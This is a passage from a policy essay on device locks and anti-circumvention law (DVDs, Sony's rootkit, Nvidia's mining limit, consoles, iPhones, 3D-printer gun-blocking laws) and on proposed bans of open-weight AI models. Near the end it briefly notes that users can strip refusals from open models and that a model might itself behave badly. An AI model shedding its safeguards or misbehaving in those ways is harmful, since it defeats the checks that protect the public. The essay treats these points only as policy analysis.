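He also expected courts to order deletions once they learned the system could carry them out. The police would get an order to delete an illegal picture from every PC, then somebody would get one in a libel or copyright case, and eventually a dictator could delete everything a dissident had ever written.

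David Safford, an IBM researcher writing in a personal capacity, had already replied to an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), he wrote that the security chip "does not and cannot control execution". It receives data and sends back answers. It was meant to protect people's private keys and encrypted files from viruses. Its designers had not tried to protect it against physical attack by the owner, as they would have done for copy protection. Safford thought copy protection was "stupid", but said that blaming the chip for it was like banning encryption because terrorists can use it.

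Microsoft made a similar case for its own, more ambitious version, saying it would run alongside Windows and play no part in starting the PC, so it couldn't block any ordinary program. Anyone could write software for it without Microsoft's approval.

These replies are persuasive about the hardware, but they don't answer Anderson's main objection. His 2003 version also describes the chip as passive. The pressure on the owner comes from companies that refuse to deal with a machine unless it runs software they approve of, which they can do even if the chip never blocks anything. Anderson's timing was wrong, though. Microsoft shipped only a small part of its design, and PC owners in 2008 could still do without trusted computing. The pressure he described later reached phones, through the banking apps that Stallman mentioned in 2022.

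### Owner override

EFF thought attestation was useful and would be safe with one change, which it called "owner override". This would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it send a false report. A virus couldn't do this, because it can't be physically present. A bank could therefore still detect that a virus had altered a customer's software, but not that the customer had altered it on purpose.

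| | No attestation | Attestation | Attestation with owner override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank can detect changes made by a virus | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employer can enforce rules on computers it owns | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| A website can shut out people who choose other software | Not reliably | Yes | Not reliably |
| An online game can detect cheating by the owner | No | Yes | No |

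EFF admitted that the last row was a real loss. It also acknowledged that some scientific projects that borrow strangers' computers would like to be sure nobody had tampered with the calculations. It thought these losses were worth accepting.

A ban on running a particular AI model has the same problem as the online game, because the person it is meant to stop is the computer's owner. With owner override, any owner could run the model and send a report that omitted it. Owner override therefore can't be combined with device-level control, though it keeps nearly all of the security benefits.

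Some manufacturers have since given owners part of what EFF wanted. Apple lets the owner of a recent Mac choose a setting called Permissive Security, which allows the machine to start an operating system that Apple has never approved. To choose it, the owner has to hold down the power button and enter a password, which malicious software can't do alone. The Mac then makes some decryption keys unavailable, so the new system can't read the old one's data. A second copy of Apple's system on the same machine can keep its full protection. This is strong evidence that a computer can protect its owner from attackers without locking the owner out.

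Phones can offer something similar. The Android Open Source Project's *Device state* describes phones on which owners can install their own key and use it to approve a modified system. The phone then shows a warning every time it starts. The project says the start-up program also passes Android a status of "green" for the maker's key, "yellow" for the owner's and "orange" for an unlocked phone. Owners of these phones can run what they like, but unlike EFF's proposal, this arrangement doesn't let them hide the modification from a bank.

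### Why manufacturers also want a law

Owners have unlimited time with their machines, and they publish what they find. Anderson expected security chips to become harder and more expensive to crack, but thought well-funded opponents would always succeed. Manufacturers can't prevent publication by improving the chip, so they rely on anti-circumvention law.

In the United States, the main provision is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the person never copies anything. It also prohibits making or supplying tools for bypassing locks on access or on copying. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of bypassing or tool supplied. If someone breaks the law wilfully and for profit, the maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and twice that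 for later ones.

The Act has permanent exceptions for some security testing, encryption research and work to make programs compatible with each other. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones. Since 2010 these have allowed people to unlock their own smartphones to install other software, but the Librarian refused to do the same for games consoles in 2012. The temporary exemptions cover only the act of bypassing a lock, so a person may be allowed to unlock a phone while a company that sells the necessary tool is still breaking the law. Similarly, Anderson pointed out that laws permitting reverse engineering, which is taking a product apart to learn how it works, give people the right to try but don't oblige anyone to hand over the keys.

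Section 1201 would help enforce a ban on an AI model only indirectly, because it protects copyrighted works rather than forbidding programs. It would apply if the lock that kept the model out also controlled access to something copyrighted, such as the phone's operating system. Manufacturers can design locks to do both. Anderson reported that the authentication chips in Sony's PlayStation also contained the encryption method for DVDs, so anyone who studied the chips to make a compatible product risked being accused of breaking copy protection. Courts have not always accepted such arrangements. Anderson also mentioned an injunction that the printer company Lexmark won against chips that made other companies' cartridges work in its printers, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 2004.

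## What happened when laws and manufacturers tried to block particular programs?

Doctorow's third premise is that a lock fails to stop the people its makers want to stop. His fourth is that the lock stays in place and is used for other purposes. About thirty years of evidence from locked products that went on sale supports these premises in some cases and contradicts them in others.

### DVDs and DeCSS

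Studios encrypt the films on DVDs with a system called CSS. An industry body licensed the keys to companies that made players, on condition that the players followed its rules, such as refusing discs sold in another part of the world. At first, no licensed player existed for Linux, a free operating system, so its users couldn't watch DVDs they had bought.

In October 1999, less than three years after the first DVD players went on sale, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian named Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a small program that removes the encryption from DVDs. They had a key from a licensed player whose maker hadn't hidden it properly. Other programmers soon found that the encryption was weak enough to break without a stolen key.

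The studios then turned to section 1201, the American anti-circumvention law. In August 2000 a federal court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting DeCSS or linking to copies of it, and rejected the magazine's argument that the program was protected speech. By then hundreds of other sites had the program, and its supporters had printed it on T-shirts and rewritten it as a haiku. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. VLC, a free video player downloaded billions of times, now plays encrypted DVDs without a licence.

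The law had more effect on companies. In 2008 RealNetworks began selling a $30 program that copied a DVD to a hard disk and kept the copy encrypted. A court stopped the sales within days, and RealNetworks eventually paid the studios $4.5 million and gave up the product. Anyone who looked for a way to copy DVDs could still find one free, but no large company could advertise an easy one to everyone else. Enforcement probably helped the studios, since American DVD sales kept growing for years after the discs' copy protection was broken.

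The industry also built a stronger lock, as Doctorow would have predicted. With Blu-ray, it can revoke a player's key if the key leaks, so that new discs won't play on that player. Hackers extracted the first keys in January 2007, about seven months after the discs went on sale. When the industry revoked the keys of one popular software player later that year, the player's honest users had to install an update to play new discs.

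### Sony's music CDs

Sony BMG, a record company, tried to restrict CD copying by putting software on people's computers. Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, found the software on his own PC in October 2005. It had come with a music CD and limited how many copies of the disc the PC could make. It hid itself by making Windows ignore any file whose name began with a particular five-character prefix.

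The software never worked as copy protection. The discs played normally in CD players, and the software didn't affect Macs or install itself on PCs set not to run discs automatically. One person with a Mac or such a PC could copy the songs and share them with everybody.

The side effects were much larger. The software hid any file with the right kind of name, so other people could use it to hide their own files. Players of the online game World of Warcraft used it to hide cheating programs, and within two weeks of Russinovich's report criminals were distributing malicious software that hid the same way. Sony BMG offered a tool to remove its software, but researchers at Princeton found that the tool let any web page install programs on the PC. In November the company recalled the discs. By its own count it had made about 4.7 million and sold 2.1 million, fewer than Doctorow's figure of six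 million. In 2007 Sony BMG settled with the US Federal Trade Commission and agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for damage to their computers.

Sony's lock fits the argument better than any other case because it failed at once, worked by watching the owner, and was hijacked by strangers. But the software was also unusually bad, and it failed partly because it had to work on PCs that Sony didn't control. The case is therefore weaker evidence about locks that a machine's maker builds in.

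### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia designs most of the world's gaming graphics chips, so it had control over the hardware itself. In 2021 it tried to make its chips worse at one calculation without affecting any others. This is the closest anyone has come to selling a general-purpose chip that blocks one particular program.

By February 2021, people mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any. Miners earned Ethereum by running a long series of otherwise useless calculations, which graphics cards do quickly. That month Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a card whose driver (the software that operates it) detected signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said owners couldn't remove the limit because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another. It also began selling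 separate cards for miners.

Miners defeated Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining. The limit on the first card failed within three weeks. Nvidia put a stronger version on new cards from May 2021, but miners were getting about 70% of full mining speed from them by August and all of it by May 2022. Between those dates, hackers who had stolen Nvidia's internal files demanded that the company remove the limit. Nvidia dropped it after Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022.

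Nvidia had major advantages. It made the chip, wrote the driver and signed the firmware. Its target was one fixed calculation with a distinctive pattern, because Ethereum mining constantly reads unpredictable parts of a table several gigabytes long. The company only had to make its gaming cards a worse buy for miners than the alternatives, not stop mining entirely. But a miner with a thousand cards lost money every day the limit held, and could pay programmers out of the income they recovered. Miners could also switch to other currencies that the driver didn't detect.

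The limit might still count as a partial success if the goal was only delay, because the second version cost miners some of their income for about a year. It doesn't seem to have helped gamers much, since cards kept selling far above their list prices through 2021. But it caused hardly any of the harm that Doctorow's fourth premise predicts. It didn't report on owners, nobody found a second use for it, and it was dropped once there was no longer a reason for it.

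A limit on language models would have to recognise a much less distinctive kind of computation. These models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which many games now also use to sharpen their images.

### Consoles

Games consoles are much better evidence that locks can work. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and for more than ten years nobody published a way to run copied games on it. The lock on Sony's PlayStation 3 held for about four years. Even the lock on Nintendo's Switch, which failed quickly, held for thirteen months.

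The PlayStation 3's history suggests that a console's locks can last longer when owners can already run their own programs. Sony originally let owners install Linux, and the US Air Force bought about 1,700 consoles to build a cheap supercomputer. In April 2010 Sony removed the feature through an update, after a hacker had used it to probe the console's defences. Owners who refused the update lost access to online play. In January 2011 hackers published the keys that Sony used to approve software. Members of the group that broke the lock said it had survived so long because the people best able to attack it could already run what they wanted. Microsoft seems to have taken the same view, since from 2016 it let Xbox One owners switch their consoles into a mode that runs home-made programs.

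The Switch's block on unapproved programs failed because of a mistake in the start-up program built into its chip, which Nintendo couldn't change in the more than ten million consoles it had already sold. Nintendo corrected the mistake in new consoles and cut modified ones off from its online services. American prosecutors charged members of a group that sold modification kits, and one of them, Gary Bowser, got a forty-month prison sentence in 2022.

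That lock failed badly, yet the Switch became one of the best-selling consoles ever, because most owners never tried to modify theirs. A company that sells games can do well even if a few per cent of its customers pirate them. The third premise therefore holds for the Switch if the lock was meant to stop every pirate, but not if it was meant to help sell games.

### iPhones, and who else uses the lock

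Owners broke the first iPhone's restrictions within weeks of its release in 2007. For years afterwards they could usually find a free program to do it, and one released in 2013 ran on nearly seven million devices in its first four days. Apple kept fixing the flaws these programs used, and by the early 2020s people who bought a new iPhone and kept it updated generally had no publicly available way to remove the restrictions.

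A private market for iPhone break-in methods remained. Brokers were offering more than a million dollars for a method that worked unnoticed, and firms such as NSO Group sold governments spyware that relied on such methods. Doctorow's claim that breaking locks isn't hard "for bad guys" was true of attackers with an intelligence agency's budget, but not of a teenager who wanted an unapproved app.

The iPhone is also the best evidence for the fourth premise. Apple introduced its approval system to keep out malicious and low-quality apps. But most owners can't install an app that Apple has removed, so a government that wants an app gone only has to persuade one company. In 2017 Apple removed apps for evading internet censorship from its Chinese store. In 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, it removed a map app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. In October 2025, at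 the request of the US Justice Department, it removed ICEBlock, an app that people used to report sightings of immigration officers.

All of this happened because the lock worked, and it didn't require anyone to break the lock or install spyware. That is closer to Zittrain's fear than to Doctorow's. The locks that fail therefore tend to be different from the ones that are put to other uses, with the exception of Sony's CDs.

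### Banknotes

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. They detect a pattern of five small rings, which appears on euro notes and many others, often disguised as decoration. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out the pattern in 2002 when a copier would not copy his ten-euro note. Since 2003 the image editor Photoshop has also blocked users from opening good scans of many banknotes. A group of central banks supplies the detection software to manufacturers, who adopt it voluntarily and aren't shown how it works.

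This block on one use of a general machine has lasted more than twenty years without much complaint. It isn't hard to avoid. GIMP, a free image editor, has no such check, and counterfeiters still print notes on ordinary printers. But central banks mostly want to discourage people who might try counterfeiting on impulse with an office copier. Against more determined counterfeiters, they rely on watermarks, security threads, special paper and the police.

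Banknote issuers also have an advantage that no one else in this section had, because they design the notes they want to stop people from copying. They can print a mark on every note, so the detector only has to find that mark. Very few people have an honest reason to copy a banknote at full size and quality, so hardly anyone minds a false alarm.

Printer makers went further to fight counterfeiting. Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to every page, and in 2005 EFF showed that the dots from one Xerox model recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time. Owners hadn't been told. The dots can also identify a whistleblower's printer.

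### New York's law on 3D printers

In 2026 New York became the first US state to require a block of this kind on 3D printers, which can build solid objects, including gun parts, from a design file. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the measure on 27 May as part of the state budget, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) prohibits anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". The Senate's companion section, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines this as technology that can ensure the printer "will not proceed to print any print job" until an algorithm has checked the file and determined that it wouldn't produce a firearm or an illegal part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames,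 major components and devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun. The definition of a printer also covers computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of a solid block, which factories use to make products such as car parts and medical implants.

The printer must therefore run the same check on every design, whether it is a replacement cooker knob or a pistol frame, and print it only if the algorithm clears it.

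The legislature left the technical standards to a working group and state regulators. Two state agencies and the state university had to convene the group within ninety days of the section's taking effect, with experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, digital security, gun regulation and product safety. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including safeguards against circumvention. The state then has nine months to write rules, and the ban on sales starts a year after that. Those periods add up to about three years, so the ban can't be expected before 2029. If the group decides that blocking isn't "technologically feasible", the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group decides that it is.

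The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software companies. It has to protect the library from misuse, since the designs would be very useful to the people the law targets.

Both sections put the duty on sellers. The attorney general can sue to stop unlawful sales, anyone who suffers damage can also sue, and a member of the gun industry who breaks the rule faces a penalty of $5,000 per product. Neither section punishes an owner who removes the block. But both still require device-level control, because the seller can comply only by equipping the buyer's machine with software that checks what the buyer does.

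Opponents won several changes before the vote. The first version required every sale to take place face to face, which EFF said would hit people in rural areas hardest. The final version dropped that rule. It also added an exception for gunsmiths with both state and federal licences, who can get written permission to buy an unblocked printer. The first version made distributing certain gun files a felony, but according to EFF, the offences for sharing and possessing files became misdemeanours. EFF also says the final version protects people who share a file if they reasonably believe the recipient won't print it illegally, though it is unclear whether this covers possessing a file in order to share it.

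### The case for the law

Supporters want to stop "ghost guns", which police can't trace because they have no serial number, and which buyers can get without a background check. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) reports that American police submitted about 1,600 recovered privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Many ghost guns come from kits, and the figures don't show how many were printed. Police also believe that the killer of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare used a printed gun in New York in 2024.

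Making these guns was already illegal in New York. When Hochul promoted the measure in March, Albany district attorney Lee Kindlon described a 2024 search that found three loaded ghost guns, a collection of homemade conversion parts and two 3D printers, according to BTPM's *Hochul turns gun control focus to 'plastic pipeline'* (2026). In support of the California bill, the gun-control group Everytown cited 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an eighteen-year-old's bedroom in San Jose.

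Police found both collections by ordinary means, which could suggest that existing law is enough. Supporters answer that police find such guns only after somebody has made them, and perhaps used them. A teenager or a convicted felon who can't buy a gun in a shop can print one at home, and a printer that blocks gun designs would at least make this harder.

Barros Farrar writes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that laws often change behaviour by removing the easy option, and that supporters are betting most people who would print a gun will give up if their printer blocks the design. This is a better argument than claiming that the block will be secure. It accepts Doctorow's point that experts can get around a block, but disputes that everybody else will too.

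### Will it work?

In a post titled *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier said he understood the aims of such surveillance but "the solution just won't work". He called it the same problem as digital copy protection, which also tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things, and referred readers to Doctorow's 2011 talk.

The comparison is fair in one respect. A 3D printer is a small computer attached to some motors, and people can build one from widely available parts, as EFF points out, so there will always be printers without the block. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because millions of people wanted to copy films and saw nothing wrong with it, whereas most 3D printer owners don't want to make a gun. Many of them may still want to replace the printer's software for other reasons, and a printer with replacement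 software might have no block.

The difficulty in stopping 3D printers from making guns is deciding which shapes are gun parts. This isn't quite the problem that Rice's theorem describes, because the instructions for most hobby printers are a plain list of movements without loops, so a computer can work out exactly what shape will result.

One approach compares each design with a library of known parts and rejects anything too similar, much as fingerprints of AI models can identify modified copies. An employee of Physna, which sells such software, told Lieb that searching by shape is "mature" and ready for this use. EFF's Rory Mir replied that a harmless pipe can look like a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hook can look like the part that makes a rifle fire automatically. EFF also argues that a gun isn't "a highly specific design like paper currency". There are many ways to make a few simple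 mechanical parts, and people can alter or split a design until it no longer resembles anything in the library.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the 3D printers in a state do a million jobs, of which a hundred are gun parts. If the software catches 95 of those and wrongly rejects 1% of everything else, it will reject about 10,000 harmless objects, more than a hundred for every gun part it catches. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the forbidden object is rare. Copiers avoid this problem because they look for a mark deliberately put on banknotes, which seldom appears elsewhere by chance.

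The Association of 3D Printing, the printer industry's trade group, supports the legislation, but its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and that it was mainly a political statement. He expected criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

The objections under the fourth premise are about what else the software might do. Comparing designs with a large library may require sending every design to a company's servers, giving the company a record of what people make, including unreleased products. EFF complains that the working group has no duty to protect consumers or to meet in public. Manufacturers could use the block as an excuse to shut out rival software and materials, as makers of ink printers have done. Barros Farrar found no current plan to block anything except guns, but reports fears that blocking will expand to spare parts, fan art of popular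 characters, or items like the printed whistles people used at protests against immigration raids.

So far these are predictions, though the iPhone's history gives them some support. They also depend on details that the working group hasn't settled. The statute permits both software that compares designs inside the printer without reporting anything and software that sends the designs elsewhere, and the first kind would be much less intrusive.

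Gun groups, including the National Rifle Association, sued the state in August 2026 over a different part of the same budget, which bans the sale of pistols that owners can easily convert to automatic fire (Vielkind 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*).

### California's AB 2047

California's bill at first matched Doctorow's warnings much more closely. EFF's *The Dangers of California’s Legislation to Censor 3D Printing* (2026) describes a version under which an owner who disabled the block would commit a misdemeanour. The bill's text limited this to owners who intended to make guns, but EFF argued that the bill would still effectively make it a crime to use independent, open-source software on a printer. EFF also argued that manufacturers could force people to buy new printers by no longer updating the block on old ones. The state would also have certified detection algorithms and kept a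 list of the printers that shops could sell.

Legislators removed most of this in stages. They narrowed a second crime, selling modified printers, to cover only sellers who intended to help others make guns illegally, and they replaced state certification with statements from manufacturers. By June, according to EFF's *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), they had also lowered the technical standard. The bill originally required an algorithm to stop "a technically skilled user" from evading it, but the amended version only required the algorithm to make foreseeable attempts substantially less likely to succeed. EFF took this as an admission that the technology doesn't work. It could equally be a sensible decision to target casual users, as the central banks do. The same amendments let people resell their old printers and exempted the film industry's prop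 makers.

In August the legislature took out both crimes and made the whole requirement conditional. Both houses passed the amended bill on 31 August, the Assembly by 60 votes to 18 (LegiScan, *CA AB2047*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said it "stops these weapons at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026).

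California's AB 2047, which requires 3D printers to block firearm printing, doesn't block anything yet. Under the final text (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for blocking gun printing. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and shops must comply a year later. If ASTM hasn't published a standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Morales (2026) reports in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that the standard is still unwritten and that printers people already own are exempt. If the department uses all its time, the ban on selling noncompliant printers would begin in about 2030 at the earliest, and it may never begin.

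New York and California haven't yet followed the pattern Doctorow describes, in which each failed rule leads to a more drastic one. Both were willing to let their mandates lapse if nobody can build the technology, and California dropped the crime of circumventing the blocks, which, by Doctorow's account, such a law will need. If the blocks are introduced and people remove them, legislators will be under pressure to bring that crime back.

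### When locks hold

These cases differ in who controlled the machine, what the lock had to recognise and how badly people wanted to get past it.

| Lock | One company controls the machine | What the lock must recognise | Demand for what it blocks | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | No | Unlicensed players | High | Under 3 years |
| Sony BMG's CDs | No | Copying of its discs | High | Never worked |
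| Nvidia's mining limit | Yes | One calculation | High, and profitable | Weeks at first, then about a year |
| Consoles | Yes | Anything unapproved | Moderate | 1 to more than 10 years |
| iPhones | Yes | Anything unapproved | Moderate, then low | Weeks at first, later years |
| Banknote detection | No, but makers cooperate | A printed mark | Low | More than 20 years, with leaks |
| 3D-printer blocks | No | Any gun part | Low | Not yet in force |

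Blocking programs is much easier when one manufacturer controls the product. The DVD industry had to trust every licensed company to hide its key, and one failure was enough to break the protection. Apple and Microsoft design the chip, the operating system and the store together, and can fix flaws in any of them. But Nvidia's case shows that control isn't sufficient. A graphics card needs nothing from Nvidia once it is mining. An iPhone or a console needs updates, new software and online services, and its maker can deny these to a modified device.

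A narrow target matters mainly for locks that block one thing and allow everything else. The copier has to detect five rings, and Nvidia's driver had to detect one calculation. Consoles and iPhones don't need a narrow target because they block whatever their makers haven't approved, but this means they are no longer general-purpose machines for their owners. 3D printers have neither advantage, because they have to accept new designs from anyone and recognize a category with unclear boundaries.

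A block can probably survive most other weaknesses if few people want to get around it. Banknote detection is easy to get around, but it has lasted two decades because so few people want to. Nvidia's limit was much better engineered but lasted only about a year, because miners could make money by beating it. Manufacturers can also change the demand for a workaround. Sony created demand when it took Linux away from people who had been content with their consoles, and Microsoft reduced it by giving hobbyists their own mode. On this count, the printer laws have a better chance than Schneier's comparison suggests, provided the block doesn't annoy the large majority who only want to print brackets and toys.

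The last condition is how many breaches the people who want the lock can tolerate. This depends on what one person can do after getting past it, however well the lock is made. Nintendo could live with some piracy, and central banks can live with some forged notes, so a lock that stops most people is worth having for them. The film studios wanted a lock that stopped everyone, because a single unlocked copy could supply the world.

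## Who applies the argument to AI, and to which proposals?

Open-weight models spread the way film studios feared their films would, which makes Doctorow's argument attractive to people who want to run the models at home. Several writers have used parts of the argument, but few distinguish laws that would change people's computers from laws that wouldn't.

The most direct application is a short blog post by the British security engineer Alec Muffett, *Hobbyists running AI foundation models at home will be the next frontier*. He predicted that governments would try to regulate these hobbyists, and that campaign groups would then have to decide whether they support general-purpose computing and free software or fear what people might do with clever programs. This choice is too stark, because a campaigner can oppose locks on computers and still want the police to prosecute people who use a model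 to commit crimes, or want developers to test models before releasing them.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the group fast.ai, made a related case in July 2023, when open-weight models were much weaker. Some researchers had proposed that governments license the developers of the most capable models. Howard replied in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a model, like a computer, is a general-purpose technology, so its developer can't guarantee that people will use it safely. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead, and warned that licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have the best models.

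Howard's argument goes further than Doctorow's. Doctorow compares the computer to a wheel, so most of his objection doesn't apply to a law that leaves computers alone. Howard treats the model itself as the wheel, and therefore objects to rules on developers too. Universality doesn't support that step, because a developer can easily decide not to publish a model, and many do. Howard's warning about concentrated power might still be right, but it needs support other than Turing's work on universality.

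In Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026), Matthew Petti sees the pressure on open-weight models as another round of an older struggle between open and closed software. He connects it to the early 1990s, when the US government tried to classify encryption as a military technology and stop Americans from "exporting" it over the internet.

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes the civil-liberties case. He describes a dissident planning a protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a government can ask the company for her questions. She may also need a credit card from a bank the company trusts. Running a model on her own machine avoids both problems. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists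 need. His argument is closer to Stallman's than to Doctorow's, because it would still apply if a government could enforce a ban perfectly.

### Doctorow, EFF and the Free Software Foundation

Doctorow doesn't appear to have applied the argument to AI models. He mostly writes about AI as an investment bubble. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (May 2026), he described AI as a "normal technology" and dismissed the idea that a chatbot might wake up and become "a vengeful god". He expects the bubble to burst and leave behind cheap chips, skilled workers and useful open-source models.

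He clearly values those models. In Pluralistic's *AI and amateurism*, from June 2026, he praised people who use AI to write small programs for themselves, such as an alert for when a plane passes over the house. He expects local models and homemade software to outlast the bubble, and he contrasted such tools with the iPad, which he dislikes because people need Apple's permission to make software for it. He would very likely oppose a law that locked computers to keep models out. His view of a law that required developers to test models is harder to guess, since his 2011 argument doesn't cover it.

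The Electronic Frontier Foundation has used the argument to oppose print-blocking software in 3D printers, but doesn't seem to have applied it to local AI models. Its recent writing on AI concerns a different abuse of power. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and criticised the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic.

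The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, has concentrated on which machine-learning programs should count as free. In October 2024 it announced that it was writing criteria, and said it couldn't call a program free unless users also had the training data and the scripts that process it. Most open-weight models fail that test. The Foundation's long-standing objection to locked computers applies whether or not the blocked program is free.

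### Where each proposal acts

Upstream controls regulate those who make chips, train or publish models, or run data centres. Device-level controls operate inside the user's own machine. A possession ban makes it illegal to have or run a given model, but leaves enforcement to the police. Current proposals include all three.

| Proposal | Target | Enforcement | Does it need a locked or watched home computer? |
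|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new open-weight models, or banning their release | Developers | Review before release, with penalties for publishing without it | No, but it can't recall copies already released |
| Pressure on hosting sites and clouds | Companies that store or run models | Orders to remove a model or stop running it | No, but people can pass copies to each other |
| Bans on Chinese models in government or commerce | Agencies, contractors and companies | Contracts, audits and lists of the software in use | No, though employers may watch their own machines |
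| Possession bans | Anyone who has the model | Warrants, seized devices and witnesses | Not if few people have it, but probably if many do |
| Limits on how many AI chips a person may own | Chip buyers | Sales records, registration and inspection | Not while ordinary computers stay below the limit |
| Chips that run only signed code | Chip makers and owners | A check built into the chip | Yes, if the rule includes chips in home computers |

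Only a rule requiring signed code would lock machines from the start. Doctorow could reply that the other measures will fail and that their supporters will then ask for locks, as publishers did with copyright. How likely that is depends on each measure's goal, which its supporters often disagreed about in 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to the site SamSearch. It could compete with the leading American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own servers. The Trump administration considered banning American companies from running Chinese models, according to Reason.

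Officials also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this theft and raised the possibility of sanctions. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubted the claim that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been out only briefly. He also thought "theft" was the wrong word, since Anthropic and its rivals had trained their own models on whatever text they could get.

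On 24 July technology companies replied with an open letter organised by Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 150 companies signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and IBM. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allies in the dispute. Neither they nor Google signed the letter at first. According to Masnick, their absence became the main story, and OpenAI and Google added their names within days, but Anthropic did not.

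The signers argued that open weights let small companies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying the leading companies' prices for every task. They said customers who run their own models keep control of their data and can't be locked into one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They wanted the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

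Most of this argument is about competition. The signers compared open weights with open-source software, but they didn't discuss locked computers or software that spies on its owner, because nobody had proposed either. The administration was considering a rule for companies, which it could have enforced through audits and fines. Many signers also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and DoorDash, which signed, was already using Chinese models.

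### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He described two fears and argued that a ban on commercial use would not help with either.

The first is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Amodei pointed out that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. The second is that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself will behave badly. He thinks open weights may make this worse, because developers can't monitor how people use the models or withdraw them, and can't easily keep safeguards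 in place. But a ban on use by American businesses wouldn't address this risk, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

That last point is close to Doctorow's third premise. Both men expect a ban on using a program to restrict law-abiding people and leave the dangerous ones alone. They differ over what to do instead, because Amodei wants stronger controls upstream:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
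- It should deter large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release. Amodei said this would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree.

Masnick's headline summed up the main criticism, that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones became harder to publish. But Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese models, which a company trying to protect its sales would have had good reason to support.

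A better criticism is that a strict test could become a ban on the most capable open-weight models, even though nobody intended one. Developers of closed models can count refusals, account checks and monitoring as part of their protection. Open-weight developers can't rely on any of these, because users can remove the refusals and run the model without an account. If regulators remove the safeguards before testing, as a determined user would, a capable open model will pass only if it lacks dangerous abilities altogether. Testing it with the safeguards in place doesn't reveal much about what people will do with it. In his statement, Amodei wrote that testing should settle how risky open models are and whether better training methods can make them safer, but he didn't say what should happen to a model that fails.

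Amodei and the letter's signers also disagree about whether a powerful model helps attackers or defenders more. Amodei is particularly worried about biology, where a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute.

### Reviewing models and banning the failures

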